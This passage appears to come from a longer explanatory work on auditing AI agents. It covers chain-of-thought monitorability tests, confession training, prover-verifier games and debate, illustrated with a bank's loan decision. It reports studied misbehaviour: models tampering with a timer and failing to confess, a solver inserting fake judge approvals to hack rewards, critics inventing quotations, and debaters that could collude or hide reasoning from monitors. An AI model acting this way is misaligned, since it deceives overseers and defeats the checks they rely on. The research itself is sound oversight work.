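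More recent tests measure whether a second model can detect the influence by reading the first one's reasoning. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* does this for planted changes and for other properties of a model's work. It scores the reader by multiplying the share of real cases it catches by the share of innocent ones it clears. A reader that catches 80 per cent and clears 90 per cent scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores 0. Longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor, and readers that saw only the chain of thought did surprisingly well compared with those that saw only actions and final answers. When the researchers rewarded models for what they wrote in their reasoning, the tests detected the damage.

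Guan, Wang and colleagues published most of the data in April 2026 in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*. They also added a filter to remove questions on which the model's answers vary too much to detect the effect of a hint. Outsiders can therefore run part of the test themselves if they can see the chain of thought.

Another 2026 test measures whether models can change their reasoning on request, such as by working through a genetics question without writing "chromosome". When its reasoning was 10,000 characters long, GPT-5.4 Thinking managed this 0.3 per cent of the time, according to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*. OpenAI considers this good news, because a model that can't reshape its reasoning may also be unable to hide things in it. But Cheng points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is far better at changing its reasoning on request. In Google's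 accidental run, training changed what the model wrote without anyone asking it to hide anything, so a low score on this test gives little protection against a badly designed reward.

A model that scores low on planted hints can still give fairly informative reasoning on hard tasks, where it may need its chain of thought as a scratch-pad. This may be less true of newer models. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Greenblatt, one of the Hugging Face investigators, wrote that it seemed able to solve hard competition problems "entirely in its head". TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) adds that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, blamed "confused reporting" for the alarm but also warned against a race to build models that nobody can monitor. Pachocki had signed Korbak, Balesni and colleagues' *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), in which about forty researchers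 asked developers to test whether their models' reasoning can be monitored and publish the results.

### Predicting the next answer

A hint test covers only the influences that testers thought to plant. A broader test is whether an explanation helps a reader predict what the model will do in similar cases. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model's explanation that eagles can fly because all birds can. A reader would expect the model to answer that penguins can fly too. If it answers that they can't, the explanation did not describe how the model decides.

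The bank told its applicant that repayments would exceed 35 per cent of her reliable income. A loan officer who reads this explanation should be able to predict that the agents would grant her a slightly smaller loan, and that their decision would not change if she moved to another part of town. The bank can test these predictions by altering the file and running the agents again. It should also ask a second officer to predict the same outcomes without seeing the explanation. If the first officer gets nine out of ten right and the second gets seven, the explanation added two correct predictions, whereas if both get seven, it did not help.

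Chen, Zhong and colleagues found that explanations by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often led readers to wrong predictions, and that the explanations people found most convincing were no more reliable. Those models are old, but the second finding matters for training because a developer who rewards explanations that people like will get more convincing ones, which may be no more accurate.

### Reasoning that drifts away from English

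Reasoning can also become hard to follow without any penalty. Anthropic found this in the training of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, according to their system card, a developer's report on its tests of a model. Belshaw quotes the passage in *Can LLMs invent a "private language"?* The company sampled several hundred thousand training transcripts and had older Claude models summarise them and rate each summary for worrying behaviour. Researchers also looked at some of the summaries and transcripts.

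On a few kinds of task, the model began writing in invented jargon, with strange punctuation and emojis, after working for a long time. It typically returned to normal prose just before it used a tool or answered a person, so someone who read only its replies would not have noticed the change.

The published sample is about a card game that looks like a version of FreeCell, where the player can park a few cards in spare cells. A patient reader can follow parts of it. The model lists the six of spades, the nine of hearts and the four of clubs and adds "FULL", so there are presumably three cells. When four cards need a cell at once, it writes "FOUR" and a row of skulls. But the sample continues like this for hundreds of symbols, and a reader who finished it would learn only why the model rejected a few moves.

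Belshaw is inclined to see this as compression rather than a language. That seems right, since training rewarded the model for winning and nobody needed to read its notes. Anthropic found little sign of deception in the transcripts and no clear evidence of unexpected goals. These findings are fairly reassuring about the model's actions, which people can check, but less so about the unreadable passages, because the researchers relied on summaries that they could not easily compare with the original.

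A developer could try to stop the drift by taking points off for skulls and jargon, but this would mean grading the chain of thought again. Penalizing style is probably safer than penalizing confessed cheating, because a model could still admit to cheating in plain English without losing points. The model might also learn to avoid the penalty by writing less.

### Solutions that a weaker model can check

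In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make models' written solutions easier to follow by training for that directly. They had noticed that models trained only to get the right answer wrote solutions that people found harder to check. People with limited time made nearly twice as many errors when checking these solutions as when checking those from less heavily trained models.

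Their remedy was a game between a strong model, the prover, and a much weaker one, the verifier. The prover solves school mathematics problems in one of two roles. It earns points when the verifier accepts its solution, but the solution must be correct if the prover is playing the helpful role and wrong if it is playing the sneaky one. The researchers know the answers, so they can train the verifier to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. They repeat this for several rounds. The sneaky prover's wrong solutions become harder to detect, and the helpful prover has to write solutions that the verifier can distinguish from them.

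Prover-verifier training works only if the verifier is too weak to solve the problems itself. A stronger verifier would ignore the written steps and compare the prover's final answer with its own, so training would not reward the prover for making its steps clear.

The training helped people as well as the verifier. As it went on, they became more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions but less accurate at judging the sneaky prover's, so the same training also produced a model that was better at fooling them. It improved the model's ability to solve problems only about half as much as training for correct answers alone.

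The method helps people evaluate a solution, but not audit how the model found it. A prover could guess an answer, work backwards to write a clear proof, and still receive the highest score. This is harmless in mathematics, but in the loan case a weaker model could confirm that 1,000 is more than 35 per cent of 2,700 without detecting that the applicant's gender had influenced the agents. Training the verifier also requires known answers, as training AgentAuditor did.

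### Rewarding confessions

OpenAI's more recent attempt adds a separate report without changing the answer. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, Joglekar, Chen and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 Thinking finish a task and then report whether it had followed its instructions, in letter and in spirit. A judge scored the report only for honesty, and that score did not affect the reward for the task, so a model that admitted cheating kept the reward it had gained by cheating.

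In one test, the researchers asked for a program that had to run impossibly fast. The model tampered with the timer so that it showed no time passing, then admitted this in its confession. Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke the rules and failed to confess in an average of 4.4 per cent of cases. This figure may understate the problem because it is a share of all cases, including those in which the model followed the rules. If the model misbehaves in a fifth of its attempts, for example, it hides or overlooks more than one misdeed in five.

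In many of the failures, the model had misunderstood an instruction or did not know it had made a mistake, so it was not lying when it did not confess. Training made confessions only modestly more honest, and it was not meant to stop the misbehaviour itself. The income agent in the loan case might sincerely report that it had followed the bank's policy, even though the policy did not allow it to leave out the commission.

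The method also assumes that admitting a shortcut is easier than hiding it. Let d be the chance that the judge spots a shortcut the model has left out of its report, and a the chance that it believes a true admission. A report that the judge considers honest earns 1 point. Hiding the shortcut then earns 1 − d on average and admitting it earns a, so training favours admission only if

a + d > 1.

If the judge believes 95 per cent of true admissions, it has to spot more than 5 per cent of hidden shortcuts for the model to do better by admitting them. This is easy when the model has tampered with a timer. But if the shortcut is so subtle that the judge would find it only 3 per cent of the time, the model does slightly better by keeping quiet. Joglekar, Chen and colleagues likewise consider their assumption best supported for flagrant misbehaviour.

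### Must training spoil an explanation?

Google's accident and OpenAI's earlier experiment suggest a general problem with training models to explain themselves. An explanation is evidence about a decision only if it depends on what produced the decision. The grader can't see what produced it and can judge only the text, so it will reward whatever seems honest. When a false account seems more honest than the true one, training will favour the false account. As the model gets better at earning rewards, it will find more such cases. Zvi concludes that developers should never train on a model's reasoning.

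Sometimes the grader knows what influenced an answer. A developer who planted a hint and saw the answer change, for example, can reward the model for mentioning the hint. But the model may learn to be candid only about planted hints. Anthropic's translations of Claude's activations suggest that it often recognises a test without saying so, and a model that can tell tests from real work could learn different habits for each.

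Another reply is that a developer can train one of a model's accounts and leave another alone. With confessions, only the report is rewarded for honesty, and an auditor can compare it with a chain of thought that nobody has graded. This works only while the two remain separate. Redwood Research notes that training on a model's outputs can also change its chain of thought, even when the grader never sees it. Models may also pick up habits of concealment by learning from older models' text. Redwood therefore warns activists and companies against focusing too much on the rule that nobody may grade the reasoning, since obeying it may not be enough.

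The rule still seems worth keeping. It has few drawbacks, and without it an auditor loses the only account that the model was not directly rewarded for making look good. The argument for the rule is strong when a grader can judge an explanation only by how it reads, but weak when someone can check it against facts, as with a planted hint or a tampered timer. Most explanations of why a loan officer or an AI agent found an income "unreliable" cannot be checked this way.

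### When agents write for one another

A single model's private working is fairly clearly separate from its answer, but a message between agents in a group serves as both. The developer may want to grade it as finished work, and an auditor will want to read it later as a step in the group's reasoning. If the developer penalises messages that admit to shortcuts, the group has the same incentive as Google's model to leave the admission out, and more places to put it instead, such as the chain of thought where the income agent left its reason for excluding the commission.

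The deciding agent could then pass its own hint test without knowing the decisive point, so the test has to cover the whole group. Suppose the bank plants the manager's note only in the income agent's files, and 36 decisions change. The bank might find the note mentioned in 30 of the income agent's chains of thought, 12 of its messages and 3 of the final explanations. These numbers are invented, but such counts would show the bank where the agents stop mentioning the note even though it still affects the decisions. If the agents have no reason in common, the counts cannot supply one for the group, and if the agents exchange vectors, there are no messages to count.

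The agents also need to explain less to each other than to a person. They already have the details of the task, they often run on the same model, and short messages save time. A developer could have a weaker model read the messages, as in the prover–verifier game, and reward the group only if that model can follow them. But a reader that trains alongside the group may learn its slang. After a few weeks, it could follow a message containing "clean null" that a loan officer could not. The developer would have to replace it regularly with a reader that had not trained with the group, and sometimes with a person.

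The bank should collect a confession from every agent straight after its own step, rather than a single one from the agent that writes the decision, because each agent can report only what it knows. It should also keep the confessions where the other agents can't read them. In Vaid's experiments, agents copied a cheat from the shared record even after a reviewer had rejected it, and they would learn how to tamper with a timer just as well from a confession that described the method.

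## Debate before human judges

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a judge who knows less than they do decides between them. Unlike a confession, which depends on an agent reporting its own faults, a debate includes an opponent with an incentive to find and expose them.

### The rules

Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two agents each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A person then judges which agent gave the most true and useful information. Only one agent can win, so each benefits from pointing out flaws in the other's case.

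"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. The first agent suggests Alaska and the second suggests Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the second agent is ahead until the first points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. The second replies that an express passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when an agent has no reply that would change the judge's mind. An agent also loses if it drops Alaska and proposes Hawaii instead. The judge never hears about Bali's beaches or Alaska's summers, because each agent picks the one objection it considers decisive.

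The judge can therefore read a few sentences about a question that would take a book to cover in full. This works only if, as Irving and colleagues put it, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They think this should be tested in each setting. Besides mathematical arguments about ideal debaters, their evidence was a small experiment with images of handwritten digits.

The judge in that experiment was an image-recognition program that saw only six pixels of each image. When the pixels were chosen at random, it named the right digit 59.4 per cent of the time. In the debate, an honest player and a liar each claimed a digit and then took turns revealing pixels. The liar won if any of the nine wrong digits would have fooled the judge, but the honest player won 88.9 per cent of the time. When the liar did not have to commit to a digit in advance, the honest player's win rate fell to 74.4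 per cent.

In the procedure described here, the agents compete and somebody outside the debate decides. Researchers also use "debate" for agents that discuss a question among themselves and then vote, as some of the groups in the AgentAuditor tests did. Those agents all try to improve one answer, and they may agree because they copied each other.

### A debate about the loan

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a training method, but a bank could also use it to review a decision its agents have already made. For example, a loan officer might have to review the agents' decision to refuse a loan to the woman with 300 euros of monthly commission. One new agent would attack the refusal and another would defend it. Both could read the five transcripts and the bank's rules, while the officer would read only the debate.

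The attacker might first argue that the agents should have counted the commission. The defender replies that the woman changed employers four months ago and quotes a rule against counting variable pay in the first six months. If the attacker then finds an exception for commission guaranteed by contract, the officer has to check only one clause of her contract.

The attacker could open with a stronger argument by proposing the longer loan, which none of the five agents considered and which would have met the bank's limit even without the commission. The defender can't answer that by defending the treatment of the commission. An attacker that wins by finding overlooked options has a reason to look for them, although it may still miss them.

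If the attacker wins this way, the officer has evaluated the decision but has not audited it. For an audit, the debate must be about the process, such as whether the agents followed the bank's rule on commission. Ordinary software can check every quotation against the stored transcripts. Agents must not be able to edit those transcripts, since Irving and colleagues note that debate fails if the evidence can be a lie. The attacker could reveal an influence that left no trace in the transcripts, such as the applicant's gender, only if it could rerun the file with the gender changed.

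### Stories the judge had not read

The first clear success came from debates between people. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) used hard questions, each with one right and one wrong answer, about science-fiction stories. The debaters, mostly students from New York University's debating team, could read the story, but the judges saw only the arguments and short quotations that the software marked as genuine.

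Judges gave a probability for each answer and could stop whenever they liked. Their score was

log₂ p − 0.05t,

where p is the probability they gave the right answer and t is the number of extra rounds they asked for. After one extra round, a judge who was 90 per cent sure scored −0.20 if right and −3.37 if wrong, so false confidence was expensive.

The researchers compared debate with consultancy to find out what the second debater added. In consultancy, a single expert argues for one answer and the judge can ask questions. They assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believed the consultant would be right 50 per cent of the time. They intended consultancy to represent a worst case of ordinary AI training, which can teach a model to sound right to people who can't tell whether it is.

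*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) repeated the experiment with AI debaters and both human and AI judges. The table shows how often the judges chose the right answer.

| | Unaided | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters and judges | not measured | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues, AI debaters and human judges | 60% | 78% | 88% |
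| Khan and colleagues, AI debaters and AI judges | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the AI experts were, for instance by having a model write up to 16 versions of an argument and keeping the one most likely to convince. More persuasive consultants made the judges less accurate, but more persuasive debaters made them more accurate, because persuasion helped the side with the right answer more than the side with the wrong one. This is some of the best evidence that lies are easier to refute than to defend, at least when a debater can expose a lie by quoting from the story.

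But Michael and colleagues found no difference between debate and consultancy when GPT-4 was the expert. Much of the benefit may also depend on the judge not having read the story. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, point out that debate helps less when the judge can see the text, which suggests that the debaters were partly finding evidence for the judge. In 2024 Zachary Kenton and others tested debate on tasks such as mathematics and logic, where the judge sees everything the debaters see, and found little or no benefit.

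The auditor of a large group of agents is in much the same position as a judge who has not read the story. Debaters could search the 2.7 million messages from the Navier–Stokes proof and quote the few that matter. But even in stories of only about 6,000 to 7,000 tokens, the honest debater missed an important argument or piece of evidence in 46 per cent of the human debates where the judge was wrong. An honest debater would probably miss more in a record of 2 billion tokens.

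### Ninety-two people and ten unfamiliar topics

Carro, Mester and colleagues reported a test with no hidden text in October 2026, in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They chose ten scientific and technical developments that most people know little about, such as mirror-image molecules and exascale computers, and wrote ten pairs of statements about each, with one true and one false statement in every pair. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one of the statements over three rounds, in at most 100 words at a time.

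In one debate, the true statement was that the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The false one was that it had paid for exploratory research and then dropped the idea. The debater defending the true statement cited Concorde, which began carrying passengers in 1976. The other argued that such aircraft had never worked: "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." A real overseer could have checked this with a quick search, but the researchers had told the judges not to look anything up, so a judge who had never heard of Concorde had only the debaters' conflicting claims to go on.

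The study had 507 human judges in five experiments. In the basic debate, 92 judges chose a statement, read the debate and chose again. The number who were right rose from 38 (41.3 per cent) to 53 (57.6 per cent). Another 80 people went through a consultancy instead, and the number who were right fell from 41 (51.3 per cent) to 39 (48.8 per cent).

The improvement from debate is probably real. Nineteen judges switched from the wrong statement to the right one, and four switched the other way. If debate had no effect, each of these 23 switches would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would happen about 0.26 per cent of the time. The researchers' adjustment for the study's many comparisons raises this figure to 2.8 per cent.

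Even after debate, the judges may have done no better than guessing. They were choosing between two statements, so guessing would have been right half the time, and their final accuracy of 57.6 per cent has a standard error of about five percentage points. They also started ten points behind the people in the consultancy, which left them more room to improve. They finished less than nine points ahead, a difference that could easily be chance. The difference in improvement, about 19 points, is better evidence that debate beats consultancy, but it is only slightly more than two standard errors.

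The judges did badly at first partly because of how the researchers chose them. Each person first said what they believed about the general topic, for example whether anyone had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. Where one side was larger, the researchers randomly removed some of its members, so about half of the remaining judges held the mistaken view. Among these 45 people, the number who chose the right statement rose from 9 to 20 after debate, still less than half. Among the 47 who were right about the topic, it rose only from 29 to 33. If only a fifth of a bank's officers started with a mistaken view, the same gains in each group would average about 12 percentage points overall instead of 16.

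Another 89 people read a debate and then answered a question about a different aspect of the same topic. They were right 58.4 per cent of the time, compared with 50.6 per cent on the question they had answered before the debate. Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit of debate carries over to related questions, because this result is almost the same as the 57.6 per cent in the basic experiment. But the experiment is too small to show whether it does. The uncertainty in the comparison with the basic experiment runs from about 15 points worse to 13 points better, and the test of whether these judges beat guessing gave an adjusted p-value of 1.0.

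Another weakness is that no expert in the subjects checked the statements. One of the "true" statements is that 3D printing has enabled the artificial fabrication of human organs, which a specialist might well qualify.

Consultancy raised the judges' average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100 but did not improve their accuracy. Debate raised average confidence from 58 to 68. A loan officer who hears only from the agent that refused the loan could likewise feel much better informed without being any more likely to spot a mistake.

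Ordinary advice from an AI, however, is wrong much less than half the time: AI models answered the same questions correctly about 80 per cent of the time when they were neither debating nor told what to believe. A person who asked one of them would have done much better than the human judges. Debate is worth the trouble when people have reason to doubt that the AI will give its honest answer, or when they suspect that it is wrong.

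### Votes, discussions and confidence

Carro and colleagues also combined people's judgements. They sorted 216 people who had read debates in three of the experiments into 72 groups of three. The members of each group had read the same debate but never discussed it. By simple majority vote, the groups were right 43.1 per cent of the time before the debate and 62.5 per cent after it. Giving more weight to more confident voters raised these figures to 45.8 and 65.3 per cent.

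Weighting the votes therefore changed the final result in only two groups out of 72, on balance. Most of the advantage over a single judge is what one would expect from any vote. Across the three experiments, individuals were right about 59 per cent of the time after reading the debate. If three such people make their mistakes independently, the chance that at least two are right is

p²(3 − 2p) = 0.59² × 1.82 ≈ 0.63,

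almost exactly what the simple majority achieved.

Larger juries could do better. About 55 independent judges of this quality would reach the right decision 90 per cent of the time. But people who read the same debate will often be misled by the same argument. If the correlation between them were only 0.1, even a very large jury would be no more accurate than ten independent judges, who would be right about 71 per cent of the time.

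In one experiment, discussion among judges did not measurably improve their accuracy. Small groups of people talked in a chat room for three to ten minutes after reading the debate. Their accuracy went from 63.0 to 62.2 per cent, while their confidence rose from 66 to 71. A bank that wants several people to rule on a debate should probably collect their votes before they talk to each other.

Judges' confidence after a debate was still a useful guide to whether they were right. Those who rated their confidence at 75 or higher were right 74 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for all judges in the same pool. A bank could accept rulings from confident judges and send the other cases to somebody with time to read the transcripts, but about one in four of the rulings it accepted would still be wrong.

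### When the judge is an AI

A person takes about three minutes to read a 600-word debate. A bank that wanted three people to judge each of 1,000 refusals a day would need 150 hours of reading daily, so it might want to use AI judges instead. AI judges had mixed results in Carro and colleagues' study. After reading the debates, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, although that drop could be due to chance. The small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent.

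These models already knew many of the answers. To see whether debate could correct a mistaken AI, the researchers told some judges to hold the false view of the topic. In that condition, Claude Sonnet 4 got 13 per cent of answers right before the debate and 8 per cent after it. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 4 to 20 per cent. However, the researchers told these judges both to answer from the assigned point of view and to change their minds if the arguments were good enough. A model that stuck to the false view may have been following the first of these instructions.

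Elasky and colleagues looked for conditions under which an AI judge benefits from debate. In their setup, one model solves a programming or logic problem, a critic says whether it agrees, and a weaker model decides whether the solution is right. Unlike in most earlier experiments, neither the solver nor the critic has to defend a position it believes to be false. They compare this setup with consultancy, in which the solver argues for its own answer without a critic.

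The judges' scores are macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. If 80 of 100 solutions are right, a judge that accepts all of them has an accuracy of 80 per cent but a macro-F1 of only about 0.44, because it never recognises a wrong one. Debate raised macro-F1 by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairs of models and had no clear effect in the other two. The judges improved mainly by accepting fewer wrong solutions.

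In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Neither was true of the other two pairs. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but a bank could test both conditions on old cases before relying on an AI judge. In *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), the same researchers add experiments in mathematics and conclude that debate helps only judges above a certain level of ability.

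### Debate as a training signal

Irving and colleagues originally aimed to train agents that would give honest answers without a debate. When one AI scores another's work during training, debate adds a critic that is rewarded for exposing answers that merely please the judge.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that training debaters against copies of themselves made judges more accurate, after an earlier attempt had failed. A larger test followed in August 2026. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained a Google model on competition mathematics. The model played both solver and critic, and a weaker model judged whether the solver's final answer was right. The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes favoured the solver, the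 solver earned 0.75 points and the critic 0.25.

Without a critic, the solver's scores kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. It had learned to insert comments that appeared to come from the judge, such as a statement that the judge was convinced. By 30 per cent of the way through training, it did something like this in about 90 per cent of its solutions.

With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 without one, and stayed close to its peak. Training on the known answers gave 77.3 per cent, so adding a critic closed about 45 per cent of the gap. The stability matters more than the two extra points, because a developer who doesn't know the right answers can't tell when accuracy has begun to fall, and so can't stop training at the best moment.

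Nobody has yet shown that debate works for tasks without clear answers. Kenton and colleagues used mathematics because they needed to know when the judge was wrong, and they warn that a judge may find it much harder to tell sound reasoning from persuasive nonsense on subjective questions. Questions about lending policy are closer to these than to competition mathematics.

People have a smaller role in this version of debate. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post with the same title as the paper, expect people to write the rules, audit the results and improve the procedure, while AI systems do the judging. They consider it impractical for people to judge every attempt at a task, because an agent's attempt can run to millions of tokens.

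### Critics that learn to fool the judge

The main objection to debate is that it rewards whatever convinces the judge, so a debater that finds a weakness in the judge can win without being right. Kenton and colleagues saw this in early trials, where the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and soon won almost every debate because the judge was biased towards long texts. They had to limit the critic to at most 150 words to get their results, and they think critics will normally learn to exploit the judge unless something restrains them. The word limit also prevents a critic from explaining a subtle error properly.

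Even with the limit, the critic rarely conceded by the end of training. One version of its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, but it received more reward for attacking them, so it learned to attack. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem. Letting the solver reply made the weakened judge's verdicts more accurate, although the solver also began using capital letters and accusations.

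Brown-Cohen and Kenton defend some of this behavior. They compare the critic to a lawyer who argues as hard as possible whatever the facts are. They argue that because they discard the critic after training and keep only the solver, the critic's bad arguments do little harm as long as the solver gives better answers. They concede, though, that the shouting and bluffing look like an attempt to exploit the judge.

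The defence is reasonable for training but does not help an auditor, who has to rely on what the critic says. If a critic attacks every decision, a loan officer learns nothing from the fact that it attacked this one. A bank would need a critic that says when it has found nothing wrong, and would have to reward it for being right about that. This may be hard to train. In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues rewarded the critic for convincing the judge of the truth, whichever side that favoured. It got better at this only slowly, even though the same model learned to recognise wrong solutions accurately when that was its only task.

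Irving and colleagues worried that people judge an argument by whether they already agree with its conclusion. A debater could exploit this by arguing for a falsehood the judge already believes. In Carro and colleagues' study, the debaters did not know what each judge believed, so its results may overstate how well debate works when debaters can find this out.

The two debaters are often copies of one model, and Brown-Cohen and Kenton warn that systems that are already untrustworthy could easily collude to fool the judge. This is one more reason for an auditor not to rely on the model that the group runs on.

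### Would a jury help?

Irving and colleagues suggested having several randomly chosen people vote and giving more weight to the better judges. Carro and colleagues report that Voudouris and others took up the idea in 2026, arguing that a dishonest debater can win by exploiting a judge's systematic errors and that a jury whose members have different weaknesses might prevent this.

A jury is harder to fool than a single juror if the jurors' weaknesses are unrelated and the trick fools each of them less than half the time. For example, a trick that fools each juror 30 per cent of the time fools a majority of three about 22 per cent of the time and a majority of seven about 13 per cent. If all the jurors run on the same model and react in the same way, the trick still works 30 per cent of the time, however many there are. If a trick fools each independent juror 60 per cent of the time, a jury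 makes matters worse, because the trick fools a majority of three about 65 per cent of the time.

Carro and colleagues tested juries of AI judges after telling some members to hold the right view of the topic and others the wrong one. When all seven members ran on Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy fell from 50.9 per cent before discussion to 48.1 per cent after. When the members ran on different models, it rose from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent. The mixed juries also had invented personal backgrounds, such as a religion or a political party, so it isn't clear whether the models or the backgrounds made the difference. Increasing juries from three members to seven did not reliably help.

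The discussions show why similar jurors are a problem. In three-member juries running on one model, jurors in the minority changed their answers 25 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for those in the majority. A lone juror who was right gave in somewhat more often than one who was wrong. When the researchers required unanimity, accuracy fell from 49.0 to 44.0 per cent. They did not test mixed juries that voted without discussion, which might have done better still.

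The study does not directly test the claim that juries protect against exploitation, because its debaters had not trained against any judge. Their mistakes and bluffs came from an ordinary model told to defend a false statement. A debater trained for weeks against a particular mixed jury might find arguments that fool most of its members. A bank could make this harder by drawing jurors from a large pool only after the debaters had finished, so that they could not tailor their arguments to specific jurors. It could also let the jurors look things up, which would have exposed the false claim about supersonic aircraft.

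## Debate over arguments too long to check

The judges in those experiments could read a whole debate in a few minutes, but the full argument behind a decision by thousands of agents may run to millions of steps. Theorists have studied what a judge with little time could learn from a debate about such an argument if both sides played perfectly.

### Narrowing the dispute

Suppose an AI, the claimant, says there are seven prime numbers from 1 to 16, when there are only six. A second AI, the challenger, disputes this before a judge who can add and test one number, but has no time to count the primes. The claimant must split its count between the two halves of the range, and the challenger picks one half to dispute. They split the disputed half in the same way, and continue until a single number is left for the judge to test.

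| Disputed range | Claimant's count | True count | Claimant's split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 6 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 2 | 1 in 9–12, 2 in 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 13–14, 1 in 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 1 | 0 | 15 is prime, 16 is not |

The judge checks that each split adds up and then tests 15, which is 3 × 5, so the claimant loses. A claimant with a false total can't avoid this, because two true counts would not add up to it. If the total is right, the claimant can give true counts at every split, and the challenger has no false count to expose.

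Doubling the range adds only one round, so for the numbers up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰, the debate takes 1,000 rounds and the judge still tests just one number. Irving and colleagues used prime counting in their 2018 paper to illustrate a theorem about PSPACE, the class of questions that a computer can settle, given unlimited time, with memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. For every such question, a fast judge can reach the right answer through a debate whose length is limited in the same way, if both sides play perfectly. Without a challenger, a fast judge can settle only questions whose answers come with a proof that is quick to check.

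The theorem assumes a judge who makes no mistakes and debaters with unlimited computing power. In the prime-counting debate, the challenger has to know which half of the range contains the false count. Counting the primes up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ would take about 2⁵⁰⁰ steps with the best method that Irving and colleagues cite, which no computer could perform. They present the theorem only as an analogy for debates between real AI systems.

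### An error that neither side can find

Debaters with limited computing power may know that an argument is wrong without knowing where the error is. Suppose the claimant defends a false conclusion with 1,000 steps, exactly one of which is false, and neither side can tell which. The challenger can only guess, so a judge who checks one step has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the error. The judge would have to check 950 steps for a 95 per cent chance.

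A sound argument of the same length looks almost identical. If the judge at first thinks the argument is equally likely to be sound or flawed, finding one correct step raises the probability that it is sound from 50 per cent to 1/1.999, or 50.03 per cent. The judge can't distrust every long argument that a challenger says must contain a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest challenger can say this about a sound argument too.

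Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described this as the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, after it came up in debates between people about physics questions. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a number several hundred digits long that is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows both debaters that the number is not prime, but the claimant says it is, divides all the smaller numbers into intervals, and claims for each one that it contains no factor. To identify a false claim, the challenger would have to find a factor, and nobody knows a fast way to do that. The security of RSA, a widely used encryption system, depends on this difficulty.

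### Writing out the whole argument

One solution is to make the claimant write out every step in a form that a person could check. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) prove that an honest debater then needs little more computation than the task itself, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The judge needs only a fixed number of human judgements, however long the argument is. In the example with 1,000 steps, the challenger would go through all of them, predict what a person would say about each, and point to the false one, and the judge would check only that step.

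The protocol also handles questions on which people disagree. In one of the paper's examples, an AI reviews research on whether caffeine helps students learn and must leave out studies with clear flaws. It estimates what share of people would call a study flawed, say three quarters. If the challenger objects, the organisers put the question to a group of raters. The claimant wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to its estimate.

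This guarantee weakens when small errors in such estimates can add up and change the conclusion. If a change in the estimates can shift the probability of the final answer by up to K times that amount, the number of human judgements needed grows with K².

The larger difficulty is the length of the written argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* notes that an AI may solve a problem with shortcuts it learned in training, which people can't check directly. A version in small, checkable steps should exist in principle, but it could be far longer. If a solution that took the AI 10,000 steps needed 10,000² steps for a person to check, the claimant would have to write out 100 million steps. The claimant could expand only the disputed part, but the challenger would again have to choose between steps that neither side may be able to judge.

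### The prover–estimator protocol

The 2025 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues changes what the second debater has to do. It no longer has to find the error, only to say how likely each claim is to be true. The first debater is the prover and the second is the estimator. They proceed as follows:

1. The prover answers the main question, and the estimator gives a probability that the claim in question is true.
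2. The prover says whether this probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into smaller ones.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the smaller claims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
4. A program works out what these probabilities imply for the larger claim. If they differ from the estimator's earlier figure in the direction the prover named, the prover gains the difference and the estimator loses it. If the prover named the wrong direction, it loses the difference.
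5. The prover picks one of the smaller claims, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 with that claim.
6. When the claim is small enough, a person judges it, and the prover gains or loses according to how far the estimator's last probability was from that judgement.

In step 4, the program draws random answers from the estimator's probabilities, so the prover gains the difference only on average. The prover also gets a small reward at the start, which is larger if the estimator gives the prover's answer a high probability.

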